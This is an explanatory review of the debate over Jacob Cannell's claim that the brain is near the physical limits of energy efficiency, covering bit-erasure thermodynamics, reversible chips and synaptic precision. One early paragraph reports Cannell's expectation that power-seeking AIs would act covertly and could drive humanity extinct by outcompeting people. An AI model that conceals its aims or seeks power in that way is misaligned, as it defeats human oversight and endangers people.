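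That is a fair answer for a takeoff lasting days, but chip efficiency hardly matters over days anyway, since new GPUs take months or years to produce. One of the first commenters on *Brain Efficiency* made the same point, expecting any takeoff that fast to come from better code, more training or more machines. Hardware efficiency matters more over years or decades, the case *Brain Efficiency* opens with, and in that time an AI workforce might make real progress on reversible machines. Cannell later agreed that the main crux for a fast takeoff is how much software can still be improved, provided that an AI can't quickly build nanotechnology that computes far more per joule than brains or chips do.

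The prize's organiser initially sided with Cannell on the qualifier, saying that the 2022 essay was clear about its scope and that the appeal to reversible computing was unconvincing. By July, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser had become "much more skeptical" because Cannell's model of a wire as a row of tiny elements, each copying a bit to the next, now seemed likely to be invalid. The third claim on the list depends on that model, which describes conventional machines, so limiting the claim to conventional machines doesn't answer this objection. The organiser still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important.

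### What Cannell expects

When a commenter took Cannell to be saying that AI can't reach extreme superhuman levels, Cannell replied that he certainly didn't believe that. He thinks AIs will obviously become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on much more power. By his estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on over 100 human lifetimes of text in about three months, some 10,000 times faster than a person could take it in, though it had no such speed advantage when in use. *Brain Efficiency* ends with the prospect of up to a trillion brain-scale agents, once hardware can run each one on 10 watts, and an economy at least a hundred times larger.

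He expects mostly smooth progress, though at a pace he calls "crazy transformative". He bases his timeline on the economist David Roodman's model of long-run growth, which he reads as pointing to a singularity around 2048. He would think a foom more likely if someone proved that matching the brain takes less computing than he thinks, if there were breakthroughs in training a model across scattered machines, if the market in rented GPUs grew much larger, or if Moore's law sped up.

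A slower takeoff does not reassure him about the outcome. He expects AIs that seek power to do so covertly, and thinks that if AI drives humanity extinct, it will probably do so by gradually outcompeting people in the economy. He suggests that most people will die when they can no longer afford the technology they need to stay alive.

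## The least energy needed to erase a bit reliably

Cannell's case for an efficient brain starts with his estimate that a fast, reliable bit operation takes about 1 eV in practice, more than 50 times the Landauer limit. If he is right, a conventional machine could do at most 600,000 bit operations with the energy of an average synaptic event, compared with 34 million at the limit. A good part of the disputed gap therefore depends on whether reliable operations need that much more energy than the limit.

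### Where 1 eV comes from

A stored bit has to survive the jostling of the warm matter around it. If the bit is a particle in one of two hollows, the surrounding atoms keep kicking it, and now and then a kick carries it over the hump and flips the bit. If climbing the hump takes an energy E, the chance of a flip is roughly

exp(−E/kT).

At 300 kelvin, kT is about 0.026 eV, so every extra 0.06 eV of barrier height makes flips ten times rarer. The table compares the error rates Cannell gives in *Brain Efficiency* with those from the formula.

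| Barrier E | In Landauer limits | Cannell's error rate | exp(−E/kT) at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 eV | 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 eV | 5.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 eV | 56 | 10⁻²⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1.5 eV | 84 | none given | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |

Conventional logic drains the charge that held a bit, so the whole of E ends up as heat. The energy required to store a bit therefore becomes the energy used to erase it. A tall barrier wouldn't matter if the chip recovered that energy. Cannell takes this argument from the engineers Victor Zhirnov and Ralph Cavin and from Michael Frank, an advocate of reversible computing, all of whom work with bit energies of around 1 eV. One participant in the later debate gave the figures in Cavin's paper as 0.5 eV for interconnect and 1.7 eV for memory.

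Cannell's error rate for 1 eV is too low by a factor of about 160 million. He says that a chip with 10¹⁰ transistors, each the smallest possible and each switching up to 10⁹ times a second, would make about two errors a month. The formula he uses actually gives up to 160 errors a second, or some 400 million a month, which is too many for any ordinary program to run correctly. But because the error rate depends exponentially on the energy, raising the barrier from 1 eV to 1.5 eV brings the chip back to about two errors a month. If anything, the correction helps Cannell's argument, because the reliability he wants takes 50% more energy than he said.

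### Energy stored and energy lost

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil disputed the inference that the energy used to store a bit must be lost when the bit is erased. The formula Cannell used comes from a part of Frank's paper that temporarily assumes a device dissipates all its signal energy. Frank drops that assumption in the next part, where he describes adiabatic switching, in which a circuit changes its voltages gradually and recovers most of the signal energy. A high energy barrier can therefore protect a bit while the machine uses it, and erasing the bit can still dissipate little energy. A commenter had made the same point under Cannell's original essay.

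Cannell replied that a conventional computer does lose all of E, that everyone he cited understood this, and that Frank's later pages concern reversible machines. The first claim is true almost by definition, since a machine that recovers its signal energy no longer counts as conventional. He also said that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that takes infinitely long or fails half the time, and that Landauer would agree.

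The figure of one half comes from putting E = kT ln 2 into the error formula. But that formula gives the chance that a barrier of that height fails to hold a bit, while Landauer's limit is the least heat an erasure must release. If an erasure failed half the time, the bit would be as random afterwards as before, so its entropy would not have fallen and the minimum heat would be zero. An erasure that never fails must release at least the full kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT, and one that fails 1% of the time must release at least 0.64 kT. Making an erasure reliable therefore raises the minimum heat by less than one kT in total.

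Landauer's 1961 paper contains a more detailed analysis, in which errors depend on the barrier much as Cannell says. But DaemonicSigil pointed out that Landauer offered the double hollow as a "representative" device and never claimed that every device must behave like it.

### A cheap erasure, step by step

Later in 2023 DaemonicSigil wrote a second post to show how a reliable erasure could cost about kT, and simulated one.

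The high-energy way to erase the bit is to leave the wall up. Suppose the wall is 50 kT high, which is ample. You raise the floor of the right-hand hollow until a particle sitting there spills over to the left. This takes nearly 50 kT if the particle was on the right and no energy if it was already on the left, so the average is about 25 kT.

The cheap way begins with the observation that nobody needs the wall once the bit is no longer wanted. Take the wall down and the particle hops freely between the two sides. Now raise the floor on the right, slowly. When it stands at a height E above the left, the chance of finding the particle on the right is 1/(1 + exp(E/kT)), and you pay for each further bit of lifting only if the particle is there. Adding up the average cost all the way gives

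∫ dE / (1 + exp(E/kT)) = kT ln 2,

with E running from zero upwards. Most of this cost falls in the first few kT. By 10 kT the particle is on the right only once in 22,000 times, so further lifting is almost free. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ requires a height of about 35 kT, and the last 25 kT of that, which provide nearly all the reliability, add less than a ten-thousandth of a kT to the average cost.

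Taking the wall down can also use energy. DaemonicSigil's model has four states in a row. The particle starts in one of the two end states, which represent the bit, and the two middle states start at a high energy and act as the wall. The procedure first lowers the middle states and raises the end ones, so the particle moves inwards from whichever end it occupied. Lowering the state the particle is moving into returns energy, and raising the state it is leaving uses that energy up again. The move would use no net energy if it were infinitely slow. The particle then hops between the two middle states with no wall in the way, and the procedure raises one of them as described above.

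The simulation tracked the probability of finding the particle in each state and limited how fast the particle could hop. The unit of time, τ, is the typical time between hops. DaemonicSigil aimed throughout for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵.

| Procedure | Average energy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a bit that has no wall | 0.79 kT | 139 τ |
| Erase by tilting, with the wall left up | about 20 kT | not given |
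| Move a particle from one state to another | 0.15 kT | 374 τ |
| Take the wall down, then erase | 0.81 kT | 1,200 τ |

The complete procedure in the last row uses 0.021 eV at room temperature, about 17% more than the Landauer limit and a fiftieth of Cannell's figure.

The four-state procedure is slow. To finish within one cycle of a chip running at 10⁹ cycles a second, it would need a device in which the particle hops more than once per picosecond. DaemonicSigil did not try to find the fastest schedule, but had the impression from a few trials that the time grows only with the logarithm of the reliability. A machine could also make up for slow erasures by doing many at once. DaemonicSigil imagines a computer with a reversible processor that does the thinking and a "radiator" that only erases the bits the processor sends it. If each erasing unit were a hundred times slower, the radiator would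 need a hundred times as many units, and so more material. If the processor ran at a hundredth of room temperature, a wall of 50 kT at the processor's temperature would be only half a kT at the radiator's, so even throwing away the wall's energy would waste little. That last argument needs a cold reversible computer, which nobody has built, whereas the four-state procedure works at a single temperature.

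### Sharing one margin among many bits

DaemonicSigil had first become suspicious of the 1 eV figure because of a different calculation, which treats a hundred bits as one object. A hundred bits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. Suppose a device could give the pattern "all zeros" an energy of nothing and every other pattern the same high energy E. If it then let the bits settle in contact with their surroundings, the chance of ending in any wrong pattern would be about 2¹⁰⁰ exp(−E/kT). Setting

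E = 100 kT ln 2 + 50 kT

brings that chance down to exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The first term is the Landauer limit for a hundred bits. The second is the safety margin, which the device pays only once, so each bit's share of it is half a kT. The total is about 1.2 kT per bit, compared with 50 kT if each bit had a margin of its own.

One reply was that if you can only erase bits a hundred at a time, you don't really have a hundred bits. This objection fails because the bits could be independent while the machine uses them and then be erased in batches. The scheme's main problem is speed. If every wrong pattern has the same energy, the bits can reach the right one only by chance, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. At a trillion tries a second, that would take about 40 billion years. The batch calculation shows that thermodynamics does not require the margin for each bit separately, but the four-state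 procedure is a better guide to what a device might do.

### Cannell's objections

Cannell objected to the simulation on several grounds, and not all of them hold up.

He mistakenly thought the code had a fatal bug because it set to zero the entries for connections from a state to itself. He took this to mean that the particle could never stay where it was. But the model works in continuous time and its connections describe only movement, so a particle can stay put without such an entry.

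He also argued that DaemonicSigil had confused an average with a guarantee. If you try to erase many bits and succeed with three-quarters of them, he said, the average energy per success may be near kT ln 2, but a working computer has to erase a particular bit on a particular cycle. DaemonicSigil answered that the average was over the energy used, not over successes and failures. Each erasure in the simulation has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of failing, and the energy it takes varies from run to run.

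His most interesting objection was that something has to lower the wall, and that reliably lowering a wall of 40 kT amounts to moving another bit, which the machine must either keep track of or erase using just as much energy. He compared a computer to a row of dominoes. A light push sets off the whole calculation, but every domino then has to be stood up again, and each must be heavy enough not to topple in the wind.

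DaemonicSigil answered that the wall moves the same way on every cycle, whatever the bit was, so its movement carries no information and leaves nothing to erase. If moving a wall always created a new bit, Landauer's own procedure would have the same problem, because it also raises and lowers energies. DaemonicSigil suggested using a heavy wheel with electric charges fixed around its rim. As the wheel turns, the passing charges raise and lower the particle's energy levels, and with a good bearing, only the particle slows the wheel. Cannell replied that the wheel would lose about 1 eV for each bit, because it has to lift the particle out of a deep energy well. But in the four-state procedure, the well rises as its neighbour sinks, so the wheel recovers nearly all the energy it uses.

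The wheel's speed still carries a little information about the erasures, because the energy drawn from the wheel varies with what the particle happened to do. The entropy of that information grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits erased, so the entropy per bit approaches zero over a long run.

### What physicists have found

Cannell told DaemonicSigil that a way to erase a bit reliably for far less than 40 kT would be a publishable result, but physicists had already published several such methods.

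Vedral, Dahlsten and colleagues addressed almost exactly the question of averages and guarantees in *Guaranteed energy-efficient bit reset in finite time*, because a single burst of heat could damage a tiny component even if the average were harmless. They studied a system with two energy levels, raising one level in many small steps and letting the system partly settle after each. Each step takes a little energy if the upper level is occupied and none if it isn't. The settling makes the steps nearly independent, so these variations average out within a single erasure. They concluded that the energy needed can come exponentially close to kT ln 2 in a finite time, in any single run as well as on average. This refutes Cannell's point about averages. But their bit starts with no wall between its two levels, so their result covers only the last stage of DaemonicSigil's procedure.

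Erasing a bit faster releases more heat. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues summarise the minimum heat for erasing a bit in a time t as kT ln 2 plus a term proportional to 1/t. The size of the extra term depends on how strongly the device interacts with its surroundings. In one model with a very strong interaction, the term at room temperature would be about kT for an erasure lasting 66 femtoseconds, and negligible for one lasting a nanosecond. They also give a formula for erasing many bits together with a chosen chance of failure. Its correction to the Landauer limit disappears as that chance goes to zero, which agrees with DaemonicSigil's hundred-bit argument. The formulas assume perfect control of the device's energy levels, which no real circuit has.

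The strongest support for Cannell comes from *Refining Landauer's Stack* (Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues, 2020), which studies the minimum energy needed to erase a bit when the sequence of control signals is the same forwards and backwards. The regular clock pulses in ordinary chips have this property.

Their argument rests on a general law of heat. The more heavily a process favours one direction over its reverse, the more energy it must dissipate. More exactly, the loss is at least kT times the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances. An erasure must send a one to zero almost every time, and must almost never send a zero to one. If the controls look the same in both directions, the second event is the reverse of the first under identical conditions, and its chance is the error rate ε. Each bit that starts as a one therefore costs about kT ln(1/ε). Half the bits start that way, so the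 average is

½ kT ln(1/ε).

The minimum energy grows without limit as the error rate ε approaches zero, so a perfect erasure would take infinite energy. For ε = 10⁻²⁵, the rate Cannell wanted, the minimum is 29 kT, or about 0.74 eV. That is close to his 1 eV, and no choice of material can lower it. Wimsatt and colleagues simulated 735 erasures of a particle in a double-well potential, with 100,000 runs of each. All of them used at least the minimum energy, and many came close to it. Wimsatt and colleagues also apply the limit to ordinary computer memory, with about one error in 10²² writes, and report 66 kT, but their own formula gives about 25 kT for that rate.

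The limit also explains the outlier in DaemonicSigil's table, the procedure that tilts the hollows with the wall up and then tilts them back. This procedure is symmetric, so by the formula it requires at least 17 kT at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. The simulation gave about 20 kT.

Only the ordinary Landauer limit applies if the erasure procedure is different when run backwards. Wimsatt and colleagues describe the right order, which is to lower the wall, tilt, raise the wall again, and only then remove the tilt. DaemonicSigil's procedure also lowers the wall before tilting. Experimenters who have come close to kT ln 2 have used asymmetric procedures too, whether or not they meant to. In a recent experiment with quantum dots, which are specks of semiconductor that can hold single electrons, the bit was the presence or absence of one electron. The experimenters raised the dot's energy gradually until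 the electron had almost certainly left, then dropped it back quickly.

A law similar to the one Cannell had in mind applies to chips that run on symmetric clock signals, but not to every machine that erases bits.

### Frank's own account

In the argument over the simulation, Cannell had quoted a long passage in which Frank said that any reliable irreversible device at room temperature must lose about 1 eV, or 40 kT, per bit operation, whatever its technology, "full stop, end of story". Someone told Frank about the thread, and he commented there.

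He said that he had been talking about conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding its signal energy and need signals large enough to stand out from thermal noise. In theory, more complicated erasure procedures can do "somewhat better" and get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer. He cautioned DaemonicSigil that most analyses of such procedures leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial, and that a realistic answer would require a detailed study of one particular mechanism. He said there was already a good deal of literature on the subject and suggested that people read it before reinventing it.

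The quotation does not support a universal floor of 1 eV, so DaemonicSigil had read Frank's paper correctly. Cannell's objection about the wall is sound only where it concerns the controls. They don't have to create a new bit each time, but real controls lose energy to friction, resistance and leakage, and those losses could easily exceed the half an electronvolt or more that a clever erasure saves. Nobody in the thread estimated these losses, and DaemonicSigil agreed that engineering would decide the matter.

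Frank also said that he found better erasure less interesting than reversible computing.

### Reversible hardware so far

Vaire Computing, a startup co-founded by Hannah Earley, is the main company trying to build reversible chips for sale. According to FirstPrinciples, Frank joined it from Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. In 2020, he had told Open Philanthropy that reversible computing had received perhaps tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

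Vaire's test chip, Ice River, uses reversible logic, and its voltages rise and fall gradually instead of switching abruptly. A power supply on the chip recovers the energy on each swing. Frank had shown reversible logic working at MIT in the 1990s. He says Ice River is the first chip to combine it with this kind of power supply, and that a chip needs both to reuse a meaningful amount of energy. Vaire tested the chip in August 2025. According to Science News' *Low power, high tech*, it used around 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computations.

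That saving is small compared with the gaps between the energy figures in this dispute. Cannell's figures for a 2021 GPU, 100 watts spread over 10¹⁹ switches a second, give about 60 eV per switch. A 30% cut would leave more than 40 eV, still far above his 1 eV figure. Ice River shows that a chip can recover some of its signal energy, but it provides little evidence of how low the losses can go.

Frank's simulations suggest that energy losses could be much lower. Commenting on Hacker News as mikepfrank, he wrote that his group's circuits used at least 10,000 times less energy than conventional logic, assuming a perfect power supply. With a 10,000-fold saving, a switch that now uses 60 eV would lose about 0.006 eV. That is a third of the Landauer limit, which is possible only because the circuit isn't erasing anything. He added that the whole difficulty lies in building a supply that recovers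 the energy efficiently enough, so the controls he warned DaemonicSigil about are also the main obstacle to his own machines.

In another comment there, mikepfrank explained why erasing information limits energy recovery. A circuit that strictly follows the rules for gradual switching cannot erase information, so circuits that do erase while switching gradually are only partly adiabatic. Someone had remarked that full reversibility saves just an extra 20% over these. Frank replied that the comparison was misleading, because if a partly adiabatic circuit saves 79% of the energy, another 20% brings the saving to 99%. The loss falls from 21% to 1%, which is about a twentieth as much.

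Reversible chips also have to run slowly to save energy. Earley told FirstPrinciples that running one at half the clock rate cuts its power use by a factor of four, because each operation wastes half as much energy and the chip does half as many per second. Two such chips then do the work of the original for half the power. By the same rule, cutting power by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many chips, which adds to the hardware cost. AI is the obvious application, since its calculations divide easily among many processors. Quanta Magazine adds that cooler chips could sit closer together, saving some of the time and material spent on moving data between them.

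Frank has also worked on a quite different design, superconducting circuits that compute with pulses travelling freely along the wires. Sandia National Laboratories' page *Michael P. Frank* lists talks on these circuits from 2023. Superconductors need deep cooling, so such a machine would have to save at least as much energy as its refrigerator uses.

In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, says Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Shrivastava, another outside expert quoted there, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because gradual switching is slow. Cannell's 2023 view that an AI could not simply move onto reversible hardware still fits the evidence, but his description of the field as one researcher and some graduate students is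 out of date.

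## What a synapse computes and the energy it needs

A synapse does much more than erase a bit when a signal arrives, so Cannell's case also needs an estimate of the minimum energy that this work requires.

He takes that work to be the basic step of an artificial neural network. Each connection in such a network has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network multiplies the incoming signal by the weight and adds the product to a running total, an operation called a multiply-accumulate. A synapse does something similar with chemistry. When a spike reaches the end of a nerve fibre, the fibre releases neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and open channels in the next neuron. Ions flow through the channels and shift that neuron's voltage, and a stronger synapse causes a larger shift. The neuron adds up the shifts from its synapses and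 fires if the total crosses a threshold.

Each spike is all or nothing, but *Brain Efficiency* argues that the timing of spikes carries extra information. At some synapses, two spikes in quick succession produce three times the response of one, and three produce nine times, so a short burst can represent a number to multiply. Cannell counts each synaptic event as one analog multiplication, or a handful at most, and so estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them per second.

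### Why precision takes so much energy

An analog device represents a quantity by an amount of something, such as the number of ions that cross a membrane. Cannell calls the units being counted carriers. Whether each carrier crosses depends partly on chance, so the count varies between events, and the variation grows with the square root of the number of carriers. At the brain's voltages, N carriers can distinguish about √N levels, so distinguishing a hundred levels takes about ten thousand carriers.

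Cannell's formula for the precision in bits, β, is

β ≈ log₂N − ½ log₂(2πeNp(1 − p)),

where p is the chance that a single carrier goes the wrong way. The count would hold log₂N bits without noise, and the rest of the formula is what the noise destroys. The brain works at about 70 millivolts, where Cannell puts p at 0.06 or more. With p = 0.06, the factor 2πep(1 − p) is almost exactly 1, and the formula shrinks to β ≈ ½ log₂N, or

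N ≈ 2^(2β).

Each extra bit of precision therefore takes four times as many carriers and four times as much energy. The table is based on an assumed 0.1 eV per carrier, the value Cannell uses, and 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second.

| Precision | Levels | Carriers | Least energy per event | Power for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 4 | 0.4 eV | 6 microwatts |
| 4 bits | 16 | 256 | 26 eV | 0.4 milliwatts |
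| 5 bits | 32 | 1,024 | 100 eV | 1.6 milliwatts |
| 8 bits | 256 | 65,536 | 6,600 eV | 0.1 watts |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 million | 105,000 eV | 1.7 watts |

Cannell chooses 8 bits and rounds to 100,000 carriers and 10⁻¹⁵ joules per event. The brain's synapses then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, depending on the number of events. He adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for sending signals along the wires. On these figures the brain's 10 watts is 5 to 50 times the minimum, which he describes as within about a factor of ten.

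The relation between carriers and precision follows from ordinary statistics, and Cannell notes that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar derived it in a different way. The figure of 0.1 eV per carrier, like Cannell's 1 eV per bit, is based on the assumption that the machine does not recover its signal energy. The result depends most on the choice of 8 bits.

### How precise synapses are

The direct measurements that Cannell cites, from a brain region important for memory called the hippocampus, give an average of about 5 bits per synapse, not 8. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues used electron microscope images of rat tissue to find pairs of synapses that joined the same fibre to the same branch of the same receiving cell. The two synapses in each pair had received the same signals, so they should have grown to the same size, and any difference shows how imprecisely the cell controls size. The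 differences were small enough to allow about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits.

The minimum energy at 5 bits is 64 times lower than at 8. Cannell replies that energy rises so steeply with precision that a few very precise synapses dominate the average. If a tenth of synapses work at 8 bits and the rest at 5, the average event needs about 7,500 carriers, and the 8-bit synapses account for nearly 90% of that. Cannell's reply is sound, but this average is still about a ninth of what his total assumes.

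His other reasons for 8 bits are indirect. Research on deep learning suggests that a network needs 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and fewer to run once trained. Analog multipliers also lose their advantage over digital ones at about 8 bits, which is a reason to expect that synapses don't exceed 8 bits, but not that they reach it.

Bartol's team measured how precisely a synapse stores its strength, which is different from how precisely it passes on one signal. A spike often releases no neurotransmitter, so a single event conveys the stored strength only roughly, and it takes an average over many spikes to recover the full precision. Cannell's formula gives the energy of a single event. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that most of the precision is needed for long-term storage, because a weight has to accumulate many noisy measurements, and that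 4 bits or slightly fewer are enough for passing signals through a network. If 4 bits are enough, the multiplication itself needs about 26 eV, which is 1/256 of his estimate.

Cannell has one piece of evidence that synapses use as many carriers as his formula predicts. He cites estimates, based on a 2001 energy budget by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin, that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical event. He treats the match as a successful prediction. But 100,000 ions is about 100 times what a 5-bit multiplier would need, so the match is evidence of efficiency only if synapses work at 8 bits.

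A commenter who works on AI chips argued that the brain's low precision is itself a flaw. In the commenter's view, people with only 4 bits per synapse might struggle to weigh alternatives that differ by less than one part in sixteen, and a digital machine with a few more bits and fewer redundant synapses could beat the brain at the same power. Cannell pointed out that AI developers have been moving the other way, from 32-bit numbers to 16 and then 8. The commenter's conclusion also doesn't follow, because a neuron that adds up thousands of imprecise signals can get a much more precise total.

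### Ten thousand molecules

Yudkowsky objected in the prize thread that Cannell's result could not be right. He wrote that about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each spike across a synapse, and the cell then has to pump them back. Thousands of ions also cross the membrane as the impulse travels on, and the cell uses ATP to pump them out. Each of these steps is irreversible, and he could not see how anyone could calculate that such a system was within a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic limit on efficiency.

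Cannell answered that one has to start with what the spike achieves. He said a synapse stores a weight, decodes the timing of incoming spikes, multiplies the signal by the weight, adjusts the weight based on recent activity, and amplifies the result so it can travel further. He agreed that a synapse would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if it only combined two yes-or-no signals into one. By his estimate, a digital circuit that did the whole job would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using at least 1 eV, with about ten times as much again for the wiring, for a total of between 100,000 and 1 million eV. The brain uses about 600,000 eV per synaptic event if one takes the low count of events.

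Yudkowsky replied that none of this explained why the complicated work needed a "10,000-fold redundancy" of molecules and ions. Cannell's formula does offer an explanation, because a device that represents a number by counting molecules needs many of them to be accurate. Ten thousand carriers give about 6.6 bits, and a hundred would give only 3.3. This explains the number of molecules if the multiplier has to be analog, but Yudkowsky was asking about the limits on any machine.

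When questioned further, Cannell said he was not certain that synapses come close to the physical limit on efficiency, even the limit for irreversible machines. He claimed only that the brain and its synapses make reasonably good trade-offs.

DaemonicSigil had already made the comparison with digital machines in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A digital multiplier that computes the product of two 8-bit numbers and then discards both inputs erases at most 16 bits, which at 0.02 eV each is 0.32 eV. Cannell's analog figure is about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times as much. DaemonicSigil added that noise in an analog signal doesn't justify the difference, because if the brain needs randomness, it can take random bits from the heat around it, a process that thermodynamically yields energy.

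Cannell called the 0.32 eV figure nonsense because it ignores the circuit. By his count, a minimal 8-bit digital multiplier contains about 10,000 devices and 100,000 short segments of wire. Each figure is reasonable for a different kind of machine. The 0.32 eV figure applies to a multiplier that erases only 16 bits, which would have to do all its intermediate steps reversibly, whereas Cannell has in mind a circuit that dissipates energy at every step. Several other answers between these two are possible.

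| What the energy covers | Energy |
|---|---|
| Erasing two 8-bit inputs, with every other step reversible | 0.3 eV |
| 10,000 digital devices, each erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 180 eV |
| An 8-bit analog multiplication with carriers of 0.1 eV | 6,600 eV |
| 10,000 digital devices and 100,000 wire segments at 1 eV each | 110,000 eV |
| Cannell's digital equivalent of everything a synapse does | 100,000 to 1 million eV |
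| The brain's total use per synaptic event | 60,000 eV (high count) to 600,000 eV (low count) |

Cannell's estimate for analog multiplication puts the brain's energy use at 10 to 100 times the minimum. His estimate for the digital equivalent closes that gap, but only because it includes storing and adjusting the synapse's weight, so the comparison depends on how much work the adjusting takes.

Nobody knows how the brain learns, but there are rough estimates of the computing involved. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith collected several in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. In the simplest models, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps three to five arithmetic operations per change. Training a network by gradient descent roughly doubles the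 computing it needs. Carlsmith's best guess was 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse, and he called learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate. A hundred operations would account for the whole gap between Cannell's multiplication and the brain's energy use, while one or two would leave most of it unexplained.

### Simulating a synapse and doing its work

Even a correct figure for the synapse might not measure what the dispute is about. An early reader of *Brain Efficiency* parodied its method as showing that the brain is perfectly efficient at being itself, because it takes one brain to simulate one brain. Cannell objected that he had compared the brain with physical limits and had never relied on simulation.

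In 2023 a commenter in the prize thread developed the objection with an example. Even if the best possible program needed 10¹⁵ operations per second to track the particles of a gas in a container, it would not follow that the particles perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Similarly, an 8-bit multiplier might model a synapse well over some range of signals, but the multiplier's energy use is what it takes to imitate the synapse, and the thinking that the synapse helps with might need far less. The commenter also expected that one could remove many of the brain's neurons without much changing what it computes, because engineers can often do this to artificial networks.

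Cannell said the same was true of a student's first deep-learning experiment. Many of the network's units would be useless, and the GPU would spend much of its time multiplying by zero, but everyone would still count the GPU's operations in the usual way. He argued that how well the software uses the hardware is a separate question.

The commenter answered that a GPU's speed describes what it can do for its user. A chip rated at a million operations per second will multiply any million pairs of numbers in a second, which a brain can't do. Someone in the comments on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* calculated that a person multiplying numbers by hand manages less than 0.008 operations per second. Cannell replied that a chip built for one fixed calculation can't accept arbitrary problems either, and that the brain can at least rewire itself.

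Cannell is right that a machine doesn't have to be programmable to compute. The gas example also overstates the problem, because evolution shaped synapses, unlike the gas, to guide behaviour. But he defends his estimate by treating the use of hardware as a separate question, which limits his conclusion to the energy of a synaptic multiplication and leaves open how many multiplications a thought needs.

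Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would do, given the right software. He warns against treating the brain's own computing as the minimum its tasks require. None of his methods directly shows that minimum, because the best way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's way. He compares the problem to building a bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. You could work out that, say, 100,000 bricks would do the same job as the steel without learning how few you could manage with. He also thinks the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear answer until somebody says what the comparison is for. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) raises a similar doubt, calling the rating of nervous systems in FLOPs per second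 "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement".

The retina shows how large the difference can be. Moravec, whose forecasts Yudkowsky attacked, estimated from his work on robot vision that detecting edges and motion as the retina does would take about 10⁹ calculations per second. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of retinal cells. When Carlsmith scaled two of these networks up to the whole retina, he got 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

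Part of the difference comes from work that Moravec left out, since the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, but Carlsmith doubted that this could explain all of it. One of the networks needed 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second to predict the output of 2,500 cells responding to a tiny black-and-white image. An ordinary image classifier, running ten times a second on much larger colour images, needs about half as many and identifies the objects in them about as accurately as a person. Predicting what cells do can thus take more computing than a harder visual task. The networks may have been larger than they needed to be, but Carlsmith did not rule out that they had captured complexity that simpler models miss.

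Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers can escape. Carlsmith lists the brain's volume and energy supply, the need to grow from a limited genome, slow and unreliable parts, and the inability to start from scratch. He thinks much of what the brain does might therefore be easier for a machine. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano told him he expected there to be at least some tasks that use most of the brain and that it performs nearly optimally. If such tasks exist, the computing they need can be estimated roughly from measurements of the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and nobody in the prize thread named such a task.

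Cannell thinks that Carlsmith included too many badly informed estimates, ignored the energy used in wires, and was confused about the limits of analog computing, although he accepts the middle of Carlsmith's range. His criticism is strongest where Carlsmith asks how much computing the brain could possibly be doing. If a synaptic multiplication really needs thousands of electronvolts, then a 10-watt brain can't be doing vastly more of them than Cannell says. That limits how much computing the brain can do, but it doesn't establish the minimum that intelligence requires.

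### Where the cortex's energy goes

The comparison so far divides all of the brain's power among its synaptic events, but the brain spends much of that power whether or not a signal arrives. Carlsmith quotes a 2003 estimate by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that, in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, 28% of the energy goes to keeping neurons at their resting voltage and another 10% to doing the same for glia, the cells that support neurons. Undoing the ion movements caused by spikes takes 13%.

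Researchers can measure the energy used per bit of information sent without deciding what a synapse computes. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues compared the energy used by cells in the blowfly's visual system with the information they carried. *Brain activity and cognition* reports the result as about 10,000 molecules of ATP per bit, which is roughly 5,000 eV, or 270,000 times the Landauer limit. Laughlin's team estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. These figures fit Yudkowsky's view of biology, but they come from a fly's eye and are relative to an ideal machine, which is not the standard Cannell uses.

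*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, a 2026 paper, reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communicating, only 1.26 times the 2.37 watts it calculates as the brain's Landauer limit. The calculation treats each new stretch of a neuron's voltage as erasing the information in the stretch before, and it uses the highest estimate of how much information that is. At body temperature, 2.37 watts is enough to erase 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, or about 8 million for each synaptic event on the low count. A detailed description of a fluctuating voltage can contain that much information, but nobody has shown that the brain needs to keep or erase it to think. As in the gas example, almost any noisy object would look efficient by this method. The paper presents the limit only as a rough reference.

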